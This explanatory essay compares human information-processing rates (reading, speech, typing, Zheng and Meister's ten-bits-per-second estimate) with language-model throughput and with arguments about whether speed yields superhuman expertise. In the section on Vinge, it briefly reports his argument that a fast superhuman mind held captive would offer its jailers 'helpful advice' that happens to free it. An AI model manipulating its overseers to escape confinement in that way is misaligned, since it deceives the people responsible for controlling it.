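# Human information-processing rates compared with machine throughput and expert performance

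## What is being compared, and the claim in dispute

Human information-processing rates measure how fast people take in information, think about it and act on it, usually in words per minute or bits per second. Adults read English at about 240 words a minute and follow speech at similar rates, and by one estimate they act on only about ten bits of information a second. Computers are faster on nearly every such scale. A language model is an AI system that can write because it has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It processes a long novel in less time than a person needs to read a few pages, and its operator can run many copies at once.

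People have argued since at least the early 1990s about what follows from this gap. Some expect machines to surpass the best human experts through speed and volume of work. Others expect machines to be limited by the quality of their thinking, by slow experiments or by the labour of checking results. "Best experts" here means the top living practitioners of a field, such as the leading mathematicians or chess players. A machine may surpass the average professional long before it surpasses them.

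### Bits, entropy, words and tokens

*Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) defines a bit as the information a person gains from the result of a fair coin toss. Three tosses give three bits, enough to pick out one item from eight. *Information Theory and Cognition* (Sayood, 2018) gives the general rule that an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. A one-in-eight event therefore carries three bits, and a nearly certain event carries almost none. For example, the letter after a *q* in English is nearly always *u*, so a reader learns almost nothing by seeing it.

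Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything a source may produce, or the average number of bits needed to identify the next item. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because most tosses are predictable. For English, Goshen College's *Entropy of the English language* starts from 27 equally likely characters, the letters and the space, at log₂ 27 = 4.76 bits each. Without the space the figure is log₂ 26 = 4.70, and the letters' real frequencies lower it to 4.03.

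Context brings the figure much lower. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had defined the entropy of a language in an earlier paper, and he restated the definition in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951): the average number of binary digits per letter under the most efficient coding. He estimated it by having people guess a text letter by letter: the fewer guesses they need, the less each letter tells them. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, give his bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. His 1.3 rested on a single subject, as Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, point out. They repeated the game online with 683 people and more than 100,000 guesses, and got about 1.4 bits, or 1.22 when they counted only the trials in which people guessed well.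 The language models of the time needed just over 1 bit per character, according to *Information Theory and Language*, an overview of the field, and so outdid people at the guessing game. (Guessing what comes next is exactly what these models train for. A person who loses at it may still write the better paragraph.)

An average English word has four or five letters and a space, so at 1.3 bits per character it carries roughly seven bits. Language models work in tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list of many thousands. A common word such as *house* is normally one token, while *electroencephalography* breaks into several. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a token of ordinary English carries about five bits, and a reading speed of 240 words a minute is a little over five tokens a second. Storing a token's number from a list of 100,000 entries, however,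 takes about 17 bits. Counting stored bits therefore gives about three times the rate that counting information does, for the same text at the same speed.

Bits also measure how unpredictable a message is, not how valuable. Random letters carry 4.7 bits per character, while Darwin's prose carries about 1.3. Sayood quotes Shannon's unease at how other fields had taken up his theory, and adds that the theory deals with whole ensembles of messages, whereas the study of thinking deals with a particular message. The measured rate also depends on what the experimenter counts as signal. Sayood collects estimates for single nerve cells that range from 3 bits per second to an upper bound of about 4,000. These estimates come from different cells and rest on different assumptions, since some researchers treat the frequency of a cell's electrical spikes as the code and others treat their exact timing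 as the code.

### One copy and many, reading and writing

Careless comparisons of people with machines usually mix different kinds of quantities. Lawrence puts human talking or reading at no more than 60 bits per second, compares this with the gigabits per second of a modern computer, and concludes that the computer is around a hundred million times faster. At one gigabit per second, the ratio is closer to 17 million. The human figure measures information in Shannon's sense, with redundancy removed, while the computer figure measures the capacity of a link, which can move a file without anything at either end understanding it.

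Lawrence guesses that simulating the brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, some 10¹⁶ times the hundred or so bits per second that a person can communicate. He puts the same ratio at about 10 for a desktop computer of 2017. The brain figure is very rough, and he marks it with a question mark. If it is anywhere near right, the rate at which people communicate is a poor guide to how much computation their brains do, and Lawrence does not conclude from the low rate that people think slowly.

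Many copies of a language model can run at once, so its serial speed and its throughput have to be measured separately. Serial speed is how fast one copy of a system completes steps that must follow one another, and throughput is the total work that all the copies complete per unit of time. Doubling a bus company's fleet doubles its throughput but doesn't shorten any trip. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast individual can generally match a comparable group, because the group has to split the task and spend effort on communication, although it may also have more diverse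 knowledge. But a group can't match a fast individual on a task whose steps each depend on the one before, since a thousand such steps take a thousand workers as long as they take one.

The comparison also depends on whether the model is processing input or generating output. During input processing, called prefill, the whole text is available, so the hardware can work on many tokens at once. During generation, called decoding, each new token depends on those before it, so the model must finish one before starting the next. Much of what looks like thinking in current models happens during generation, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

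The resulting ratios differ widely, as a hypothetical system with round numbers shows. One copy of the system reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 100, and its operator runs 1,000 copies. The human reads 240 words a minute.

| Quantity | Tokens per second | Multiple of the human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Input processing, one copy | 10,000 | about 1,900 |
| Generation, one copy | 100 | about 19 |
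| Generation, 1,000 copies together | 100,000 | about 19,000 |

All three multiples are correct, so a writer can choose whichever best supports their case. The input multiple is relevant to searching a library. The multiple of 19 is relevant to a long argument in which each step depends on the last, where the other 999 copies hardly help. Even that multiple compares amounts of text rather than amounts of thought. A model may write several thousand tokens to reach a conclusion that a specialist sees at a glance, or reach in one line a conclusion that takes the specialist a morning.

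### Faster minds and better minds

The classic statement of the claim is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, which involves more than speed and which he found hard to describe. He thought even the weak kind would be hard to confine. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would, over some years of his own time, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. To illustrate the difference between the two kinds, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, greatly sped up, would reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of living that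 way. He allowed that it might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

Vinge's essay contains both the best short argument against relying on throughput, which is the dog, and the best short argument for it. Vinge wrote that animals often adapt to a new problem no faster than natural selection works, with the trials taking place in the world itself. People run the trials in their heads, as "what if's", and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals. The argument's weak point is that people did not get ahead of evolution by speed alone. Someone who imagines a bridge before building it uses concepts that no other animal has, and is running a different kind of trial from those of natural selection. Vinge's example combines a gain in speed with a gain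 in quality and does not show how much each contributed.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* separates the two more carefully and adds numbers of workers as a third route. A speed superintelligence does all that a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, by a margin like the one between people and other animals. (In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) Bostrom had measured superintelligence against the best human brains and left out companies and the scientific community. The 2014 scheme admits an organisation if it is capable enough.)

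*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's description of speed superintelligence. An emulation of a human brain running at ten thousand times normal speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to it to sink towards the carpet over several hours. The reading figure is right, since a book of 80,000 words takes five and a half hours at 240 words a minute, and a ten-thousandth of that is two seconds. The teacup figure is somewhat too high, since a one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds and would seem to take an hour and a quarter, but the outside world would still seem very slow.

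Each form suits different work. Speed helps most with long chains of dependent steps, and numbers help most with tasks whose parts people can pursue and verify separately. Bostrom thought that some problems might be solvable only by higher-quality intelligence, because their parts depend on one another and nobody can check a partial solution on its own. He doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*. But he also held that any of the three forms could, over time, develop the technology to create the others. That gives the throughput camp a second argument, that speed may eventually produce quality even if the two are different.

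The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) found this an odd conclusion to draw about greatly sped-up intelligence. Speeding up a dog would never lead it to design a cleverer one, which suggests why the conclusion is odd. Bostrom had long considered the same puzzle. In *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a message to a mailing list, he asked whether merely speeding up a human brain would make it superintelligent, and whether the same was true of a dog's. He noted that any person of normal intelligence, given enough scrap paper, can act as a universal Turing machine, which means carrying out by hand any computation that a computer can. No dog can do that, so the two cases really do differ. But this guarantees less than it seems to, because the person still needs the right procedure to follow, and in research the procedure is usually missing.

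The history of science and music offers some indirect evidence on whether more people produce more major work. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* observed that Europe in 1700 had fewer than 200 million people and still had Newton, and that a huge increase in trained composers has not brought a thousand Mozarts. By their own count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, which they blamed on science's limited capacity to notice and spread good work. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment was much harder than the last.

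This is a forum thread that gives the counts without their data, and one participant conceded that all the proposed explanations fit the facts. The explanations have different implications for machines. If attention is scarce, a large number of machine-made results makes it scarcer, whereas if the easy problems are gone, more thinking still helps, but each discovery takes more of it.

### Two formulas

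Suppose that a machine accelerates a share s of a project's working time by a factor k and leaves the rest alone. The project then takes (1−s) + s/k of its old duration, and the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1−s) + s/k).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. A ten-month project might involve eight months of thinking and programming and two months of waiting for experiments. If the thinking and programming go 50 times faster (s = 0.8, k = 50), those eight months shrink to about five days, but the two months of waiting remain, so the whole project runs about 4.6 times faster. Because the waiting is a bottleneck, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 5 times faster. Raising k from 50 to 5,000 therefore adds little, whereas raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 with k at 50 lifts the speed-up to about 8.5.

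The formula holds if the stages follow one another without overlap and the project otherwise stays the same. Real projects change when one part speeds up. A team that gets its analysis in an hour may design fewer and better experiments, which shortens the slow part, or may spend weeks checking the machine's output, which lengthens it. A very fast mind might also choose projects that suit its speed. Bostrom expected such a mind to cope with the slowness of the world partly by being virtual or very small, which in the formula means choosing projects with s close to 1.

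The other formula concerns repeated attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1−p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, the probability of at least one success is about 95%. In theory, a system that fails 99% of the time becomes nearly dependable if its operator can run it 300 times.

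Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. A success rate of 1% over a set of problems may mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of solving any given problem, in which case 300 attempts at each will solve about 95% of them. It may also mean that the system always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case 300 attempts will still solve only 1%. Copies of one model share the same training and many of the same weaknesses, so real cases fall between these two. In Vinge's example of the dog, p is zero, so increasing the number of attempts n does not help.

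Someone also has to recognise the right answer. If answers can be verified easily and reliably, as with a formal proof or a program that has good tests, a computer can discard the failures and the 95% chance of success holds. If there is no way to tell right answers from wrong ones, the operator has to pick one of the 300 at random, and the chance of success is back to 1%. An imperfect check gives a chance between the two, often lower than one would guess. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. From 300 attempts, it would accept about three right answers and fifteen wrong ones, so an accepted answer would be right roughly one time in six. A stricter check or a higher p would improve those odds, but more attempts would not, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

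## The estimate that people act on ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people act on about ten bits of information per second. This is the best-known estimate of that rate and one of the lowest. They reached it by converting laboratory results and competition records from most of a century into bits, and ran no new experiments. A computer's data rate is an enormous multiple of this figure, but what that comparison means depends on what the ten bits measure.

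### What counts as a different action

The number of different things a person might do in the next second depends on how finely an observer measures them, since a scratch of the toe recorded in microns has far more versions than one recorded in centimetres. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by considering only people who have a definite task. When someone is typing out a manuscript, pressing *a* instead of *s* counts as a different action, but taking 92 milliseconds over the keystroke instead of 91 does not, because the text comes out the same.

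They list the actions that differ for the task, estimate how probable each is, and compute the entropy H(A) of the next action. Then they subtract the noise. This is H(A|C), the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the whole context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far:

I = H(A) − H(A|C).

If a typist makes no mistakes, an onlooker who can see the manuscript can predict every keystroke, so the noise term is zero and the information equals H(A). Random slips would raise the noise term and lower the information. Dividing the information by the time taken gives the behavioural information rate in bits per second.

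An advanced typist writes 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten keystrokes a second. Zheng and Meister take English to carry about one bit per character, so the typist works at ten bits a second. One bit per keystroke is reasonable, even though the keyboard has dozens of keys, because typists rely on the predictability of English. Their speed drops steeply when they copy random letters. If it dropped to two letters a second, for example, the rate would still be about nine bits a second, since each random letter carries 4.7 bits.

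The typist's fingers might be the limit, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates perceiving from moving. They chose blindfold cube-solving, in which the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so the solver took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. (The preprint has 10¹⁶ instead of 10¹⁹, which must be a misprint, because 2⁶⁵ is about 3.7 × 10¹⁹.) Solvers tend to spend about as long looking as turning, which suggests that their hands are not much slower than their perception.

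Short-term memory could still be slowing the cube solver down. In the memory sport of Speed Cards, contestants study a shuffled deck for as long as they like and start to recall its order five minutes after they first saw it. A deck has 52! possible orders, about 2²²⁶, and the 2018 record-holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds. That is 17.7 bits a second, so the longer wait did not lower the rate.

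Zheng and Meister's other tasks include these:

| Task | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in five minutes |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 | reaction times |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 | 36 placements, 3–4 pieces a second |
| StarCraft, professionals | 10 | up to 1,000 actions a minute |
| Moving the arm between targets | 10–12 | bursts of up to 20 seconds |
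| Following a talk in English | about 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7–9 letters per glance |
| Recognising objects in a brief display | 30–50 | about two objects in half a second |

Redoing the arithmetic changes some of these entries. A choice among 36 placements is worth 5.2 bits, so a Tetris player who makes three or four of them a second reaches 16 to 21 bits a second rather than 7. For StarCraft, a fast-moving battle video game, the paper's appendix gives 16.7 rather than 10. The reading figure looks too high because it assumes each glance of 200 to 250 milliseconds takes in seven to nine new letters, which works out at 336 to 540 words a minute. At the ordinary 240 words a minute and one bit per character, a reader takes in about 20 bits a second.

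None of these corrections moves a task out of the range of about 5 to 50 bits per second. Zheng and Meister consider their rougher estimates reliable to within a factor of two, and Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the usual range as 5 to 20. "Ten" is best read as an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister chose tasks with a clear right answer because their method needs one, and they say a rate would be hard to define for dancing or dreaming.

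### Why the estimates differ

Psychologists began measuring human performance in bits within a few years of Shannon's 1948 paper, which founded information theory. In 1952 William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever of up to ten lamps lit up. Reaction time rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices (Lam and Zénon, 2021, *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*). Each doubling of the choices adds one bit, and each bit added the same amount of time, which implies a constant rate. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953 with the choices measured in bits and found a rate of about five bits a second.

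Paul Fitts extended the idea to movement in 1954. He had people move a forearm rapidly back and forth between targets. He defined the difficulty of each movement as log₂(2D/W) bits, where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of 4 bits, so reaching it in 0.4 seconds gives a rate of 10 bits a second. Fitts found that the rate stayed much the same as he varied distance and width, because people slowed down for harder targets. Well-practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits a second.

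George Miller's 1956 paper, which often comes up in this connection, describes a limit on how much a person can hold in mind at once, not on how fast they can replace it. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on limiting machines to human abilities, summarises Miller's limit as a working memory of about seven concepts, plus or minus two. In 1957, John Pierce and John Karlin of Bell Laboratories measured a rate by having people read lists of words aloud as quickly as possible, and got around 40 bits a second. The 60 bits a second that Lawrence used in his comparison of people with computers came from a 1998 paper by Charlotte Reed and Nathaniel Durlach.

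The published rates run from about 5 to 60 bits a second, and much of the spread comes from how the experimenters treat redundancy. A typist making ten keystrokes a second works at 10 bits a second if English carries one bit per character, and at 12 if it carries the 1.22 that Ren and colleagues measured. Counting only the frequencies of single letters gives 40, and treating all 27 characters as equally likely gives 48. Zheng and Meister's figure for speech, 39 bits a second across 17 languages, also includes much of the redundancy, as they acknowledge.

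Practice also affects the rate. Adults have spent decades reading aloud, whereas Hick's subjects had to learn which key went with which lamp. A rate measured over a very short time can also mislead. The figure for recognising objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. Most of them recognised two. If people know about a thousand drawable nouns, each name carries about ten bits, and two names in half a second make 40 bits a second. But the viewers could continue working out what they had seen after the drawings disappeared, and they did not have to sustain that pace.

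The figure also depends on the kind of mental work. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts cognitive control, the deliberate management of one's own thinking and responses, at only three to four bits a second. Lam and Zénon had eleven people follow a moving target with a joystick and varied how predictable its path was. They argued that people process only the unpredictable part of the path, because the rest can come from a model already in the head. They estimated each person's delay between seeing and moving, usually about a quarter of a second. They then measured how much information the target's position one delay earlier added about the person's current movement, beyond what the person's previous movements already provided. This came to between 1 and 12 bits a second and rose as the target became harder to predict, so this task did not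 show the constant rate Hick had found. People may reach roughly ten bits a second in demanding tasks and use far less the rest of the time.

### The senses and the "inner brain"

Zheng and Meister are mainly interested in how this rate compares with what the senses take in. They start with a single cone, one of the cells in the eye that respond to light in the daytime. Its voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with about one millivolt of noise, so it can signal roughly 100 different levels, and it can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives 270 bits a second for each cone, or 1.6 billion for the six million cones of one eye. They round this to 10⁹, which is 100 million times the ten bits a second that a person acts on. They suggest that this ratio may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

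The size of the gap depends on where one measures. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and with 50 electrical spikes a second on each and two bits per spike, it could carry 100 million bits a second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite recordings from guinea-pig eyes which, scaled up to the human eye, give about ten million, making the gap a factor of a million. The figure for the cones is also a capacity, the most they could transmit if the light on each one varied quickly and independently. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones receive nearly the same light. Zheng and Meister removed this kind of redundancy from English before counting the typist's bits, but did not remove it from the cones' signal. A fair comparison would give a smaller but still very large gap.

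"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" describes the gap between how much the senses take in and how slowly people act by dividing the brain in two. The "outer brain" deals with the senses and muscles and handles millions of signals in parallel. The "inner brain" receives the few bits that matter at the moment, combines them with goals and memories, and chooses what to do. It appears to work on one thing at a time. People given two tasks at once reliably start the second one late, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another.

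Zheng and Meister find the low rate puzzling because the inner brain does not seem short of neurons. They estimate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough for 5,000 fruit flies, and each fly manages aerobatics, navigation and courtship with fewer than 200,000. They have two untested guesses. The first is that thinking may have inherited a design for one task at a time, because the earliest brains steered an animal towards food and an animal can only be in one place. The second is that the brain may need so many neurons to reroute its signals every few tenths of a second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister gives the example of a driver who glances from the mirror to the speedometer and needs a different ten bits with each glance.

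### Movement without awareness

The main objection to the estimate is that it leaves out what the body does without deliberate choice. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was nearly airtight for conscious tasks, but that also counting the unconscious control of standing and walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate".

Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. It takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each of them ten positions (3.3 bits), and records them ten times a second. This repeats the mistake of counting the keys on the keyboard. A knee is nearly always close to where it was a tenth of a second before, and it moves together with the hip and the ankle, so most of those bits are predictable. Many of the rest make no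 difference to what the person is doing.

Still, correcting for this does not answer Sauerbrei's objection. Balancing on a moving bus is a task with a clear standard of success, and the passenger's legs and back make many corrections at once while the passenger thinks about something else. Lam and Zénon measured up to 12 bits a second for a single hand following a target along one line. If the body independently corrects even a handful of joints at half that rate, the total exceeds ten bits a second, though nobody seems to have measured it.

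Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mostly in terms of learning. They cite an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw stripes across about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180, and this narrower range changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Even if a kitten's brain absorbed the change perfectly, it learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a good argument against the idea that vast amounts of visual detail must be entering the brain unnoticed, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point about control from moment to moment.

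Their calculation for flies comes closer to addressing his point. They used published recordings of tethered flies steering against a rotating scene to calculate a rate of 0.62 bits a second, about a hundredth of what one neuron in the fly's visual system carries about the same kind of motion. Low rates may therefore hold for reflexes as well, although the calculation covered only one dimension of flight in a tethered animal. In Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister allows that unconscious processing could in principle be faster, says he has seen no evidence of it, and notes that most of the tasks were conscious ones. On present evidence, ten bits a second is an estimate for deliberate behaviour, and the rate for the whole person is unknown.

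### A rate of choosing, not of thinking

Even for deliberate behaviour, the estimate leaves out the thought behind each choice. Choosing one of 35 legal moves in chess is worth about five bits. If the choice takes three minutes, the player's rate is 0.03 bits a second, about 350 times lower than the typist's. That ratio does not measure how much thought copying a manuscript takes compared with choosing a chess move.

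A machine can also do a great deal of computing to produce a small output. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an image-recognition program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It takes in 1.2 million bits per picture and gives out ten, and almost all of its computing goes into finding those ten. Lawrence made a similar point about people when he compared the human mind to a racing engine on bicycle wheels, which has great power but very little means of transmitting it. He compared a computer to a go-kart, whose small engine suits its tyres. He also described a man who comes home and, without a word, makes his grieving partner her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she knows that he knows she is grieving. The message is tiny in Shannon's sense, but it means so much because of everything the two of them already share.

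Dividing a computer's data rate by ten bits per second does not give a ratio of thinking speeds, because a connection such as the gigabit link in Lawrence's comparison carries data without making choices. The ratio is much smaller when both sides are measured in words per minute. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 4,500 words a minute, about 38 times the typist's 120. Even this comparison is between different tasks, since the typist is copying text and the model is composing it.

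Zheng and Meister themselves expect machines to pull far ahead. They write that machines will excel at every task people now perform, simply because computing power doubles every two years. They find the debate over whether self-driving cars will match human drivers already quaint, since engineers designed roads and junctions for creatures that process ten bits a second. Once the last human driver retires, society can rebuild the roads for machines that think at kilobits a second, and people should then keep off them, as snails should keep off motorways. (Organisers of StarCraft contests, they note, already have to slow programs down to a human rate of action.)

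The claim about roads is plausible, because driving consists of frequent small choices with quick feedback, and choosing faster is an obvious advantage. The claim about every task needs an argument that the paper does not give, since more speed doesn't necessarily produce better answers, as Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind suggests. The ten-bit estimate doesn't supply that argument, because it shows that people choose slowly, and the best mathematicians choose about as slowly as everyone else.

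### Would a faster connection to the brain help?

Elon Musk has said that a purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is to help people keep up with machines by linking brains directly to computers, so that speech and typing no longer hold them back. He has called the slowness of fingers a "bandwidth problem". Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. In their view, people feel that their inner life is much richer than their speech because they mistake being able to think any of a thousand things in the next second for thinking all of them.

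Existing brain-computer interfaces can't settle the matter because they are still slower than a healthy person's hands and mouth. One implant that decodes imagined handwriting reaches 90 characters a minute, which Zheng and Meister count as 1.5 bits a second. Another that decodes attempted speech reaches 62 words a minute, about half the typist's rate. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing at targets managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with the Brainfingers interface and 4.8 to 6.4 with an ordinary mouse.

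*SONIC*, a preprint that proposes a standard test for brain-computer interfaces, reports a much higher rate in sheep. Experimenters played the sheep rapid sequences of tones, recorded from the auditory cortex with a Paradromics implant, and identified the tones from the recordings at over 200 bits per second. The result shows that an implant can read signals out of a brain quickly, but the information came from the experimenters' choice of tones rather than from any decision by the sheep.

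In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Boxuan Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns this distinction into a general argument by separating how many signals an interface can record, how many mental states a computer can decode from them, and how many of those the person can confirm as intended. The third number can be far smaller than the other two. A speech implant may pick up a word that its user is about to say, but also one that the user is reading silently, has considered and dropped, or is trying to suppress. Someone has to choose which of these to send, and people make such deliberate choices slowly. Prediction helps somewhat, because a system that correctly guesses the rest of a sentence saves its user several choices.

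Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, especially for paralysed people whose natural channels no longer work, and then sharply diminishing returns. More electrodes would still be useful, since a computer may need a huge volume of recordings to recover a slow stream of intentions reliably. Jiang is more cautious than Zheng and Meister about the limit itself. All the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they don't show whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans that never reaches the hands or the mouth. The cube solvers and card memorisers are evidence against a faster stream, because they were slow even when they only had to look. But they had to memorise what they saw, and nobody has yet measured perception in a way that avoids memory altogether.

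## How fast people read and listen, and how fast models take in text

Adults read English silently at about 240 words a minute. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists usually put the figure at 300. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, traced that higher figure to experiments that mostly used short texts and small or unusually able groups. In one of the first, from 1901, the experimenter timed twenty university students reading pages of a novel. A table from 1978, still in use in 2016, gave an average of 308 words a minute for ten readers, who appear to have been MIT undergraduates. Larger studies that the table's author had helped to run a few years earlier gave 190 to 265.

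Brysbaert collected 190 studies with 18,573 participants who read ordinary text silently for pleasure or comprehension. The averages for English were 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which uses shorter words. Most adults fall between 175 and 300 for non-fiction and between 200 and 320 for fiction. Reading aloud is slower, at 183. The average for all adults is probably a little below 238, because most participants were university students. In one study that also tested people outside the university, the students read at 248 words a minute and the others at 218.

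Many of the tests lasted only a minute or two, and Brysbaert wondered whether they measured a pace that people can't keep up for long. Warren (2019), in *Most comprehensive review to date*, reports that rates on very short passages ranged from just over 100 words a minute to nearly 400, while rates on longer texts were closer to the average. This suggests that short tests give more variable results but don't overestimate reading speed. In the longest study, 16 Kodak employees read for 80 minutes without a break and averaged 218 words a minute.

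Reading speed also depends on the reader's purpose. The psychologist Ronald Carver compared reading to a gearbox with five gears: 138 words a minute for memorising a text, 200 for learning it, 300 for ordinary reading, 450 for skimming and 650 for finding a particular word. Brysbaert's averages suggest that 300 is too high for ordinary reading, but the differences between these speeds matter in any comparison with a machine, because "reading" a paper can mean any of the five activities.

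### Following speech

Listeners can follow speech well above normal talking speed and the 140 to 180 words a minute of audiobooks. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, had the same people read texts silently at their own pace and listen to matched texts at various speeds. Listening comprehension held up at 270 words a minute and fell steeply at 315. The participants read these texts silently at an average of 269 words a minute. If reading and listening have the same limit, it probably comes from understanding language rather than from sight or hearing.

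Work on different languages gives some support to this. The figure of 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019). Languages carry between five and eight bits a syllable, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research organisation. To reach 39 bits a second, speakers would need nearly eight syllables a second at five bits each, or about five syllables a second at eight bits each. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable do talk faster, which makes the information rates nearly equal. Still, 39 bits a second is the rate at which people choose to talk, and Kuperman and colleagues' listeners could follow speech at almost twice the normal speed.

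Students test this limit when they speed up recorded lectures. In *Learning in double time*, Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2021) showed 231 undergraduates two lectures with slides, one on property valuation and one on the Roman Empire, and told them not to pause or take notes. The students answered 20 questions on each lecture immediately and another 20 on each a week later. The questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so a separate group of 123 who answered all of them without seeing the lectures still got 41% right.

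| Playback speed | Words a minute | Minutes for both lectures | Score straight away | Score after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 157–166 | 27.4 | 65% | 59% |
| 1.5 times | 234–249 | 18.3 | 60% | 54% |
| 2 times | 314–332 | 13.7 | 62% | 53% |
| 2.5 times | 393–416 | 11.0 | 55% | 50% |

(The speaking rates at 1.5 times come from dividing the word counts by the running times, because the rates printed in the paper don't match its own durations.)

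Only the fastest group did significantly worse than the group at normal speed. Students could score 41% without watching, and watching at normal speed raised this by 24 percentage points in 27 minutes, or 0.9 points a minute. The gain was 1.5 points a minute at double speed and 1.3 at 2.5 times speed. It therefore peaked at around 320 words a minute, close to the 300 that Carver had found to be the best rate for both readers and listeners to take in information. But students could not easily use the time they saved to learn more. Watching twice at double speed was better than watching once at normal speed only if the second viewing came just before the delayed test.

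Other experiments found larger losses from faster playback. On ScienceAlert, the cognitive scientist Marcus Pearce describes a meta-analysis of 24 studies in which the losses were very small up to 1.5 times normal speed and moderate to large from double speed upwards. In a class that averages 75%, playing the lecture at 1.5 times speed would lower the average by about 2 points, and playing it at 2.5 times speed would lower it by about 17. *Facilitating or hindering learning* (Huang, Du and Yang, 2025) combined 12 papers and found that faster playback lowered scores by 0.41 standard deviations on remembering the material and 0.50 on applying it to new problems. If the standard deviation is 20 points, scores fall by about 8 and 10 points.

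### Why speed reading loses understanding

A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps and see only a few letters clearly at each stop. Brysbaert repeats a rough calculation by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg, in which four stops a second at seven letters each come to 280 words a minute. To read 1,000 words a minute with the same number of stops, a person would have to take in 25 letters at each stop, more than three times as many as the eye sees clearly, or skip most of the text.

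Some speed-reading apps flash one word after another at the centre of the screen so that the eyes needn't move. A 2016 review by Keith Rayner, Elizabeth Schotter and colleagues, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*, found that eye movements take up no more than a tenth of reading time. By Amdahl's law, removing them would make reading at most about 1.1 times as fast, raising 238 words a minute to about 264. The larger obstacle is recognising words and working out how they combine, and a faster display doesn't speed that up.

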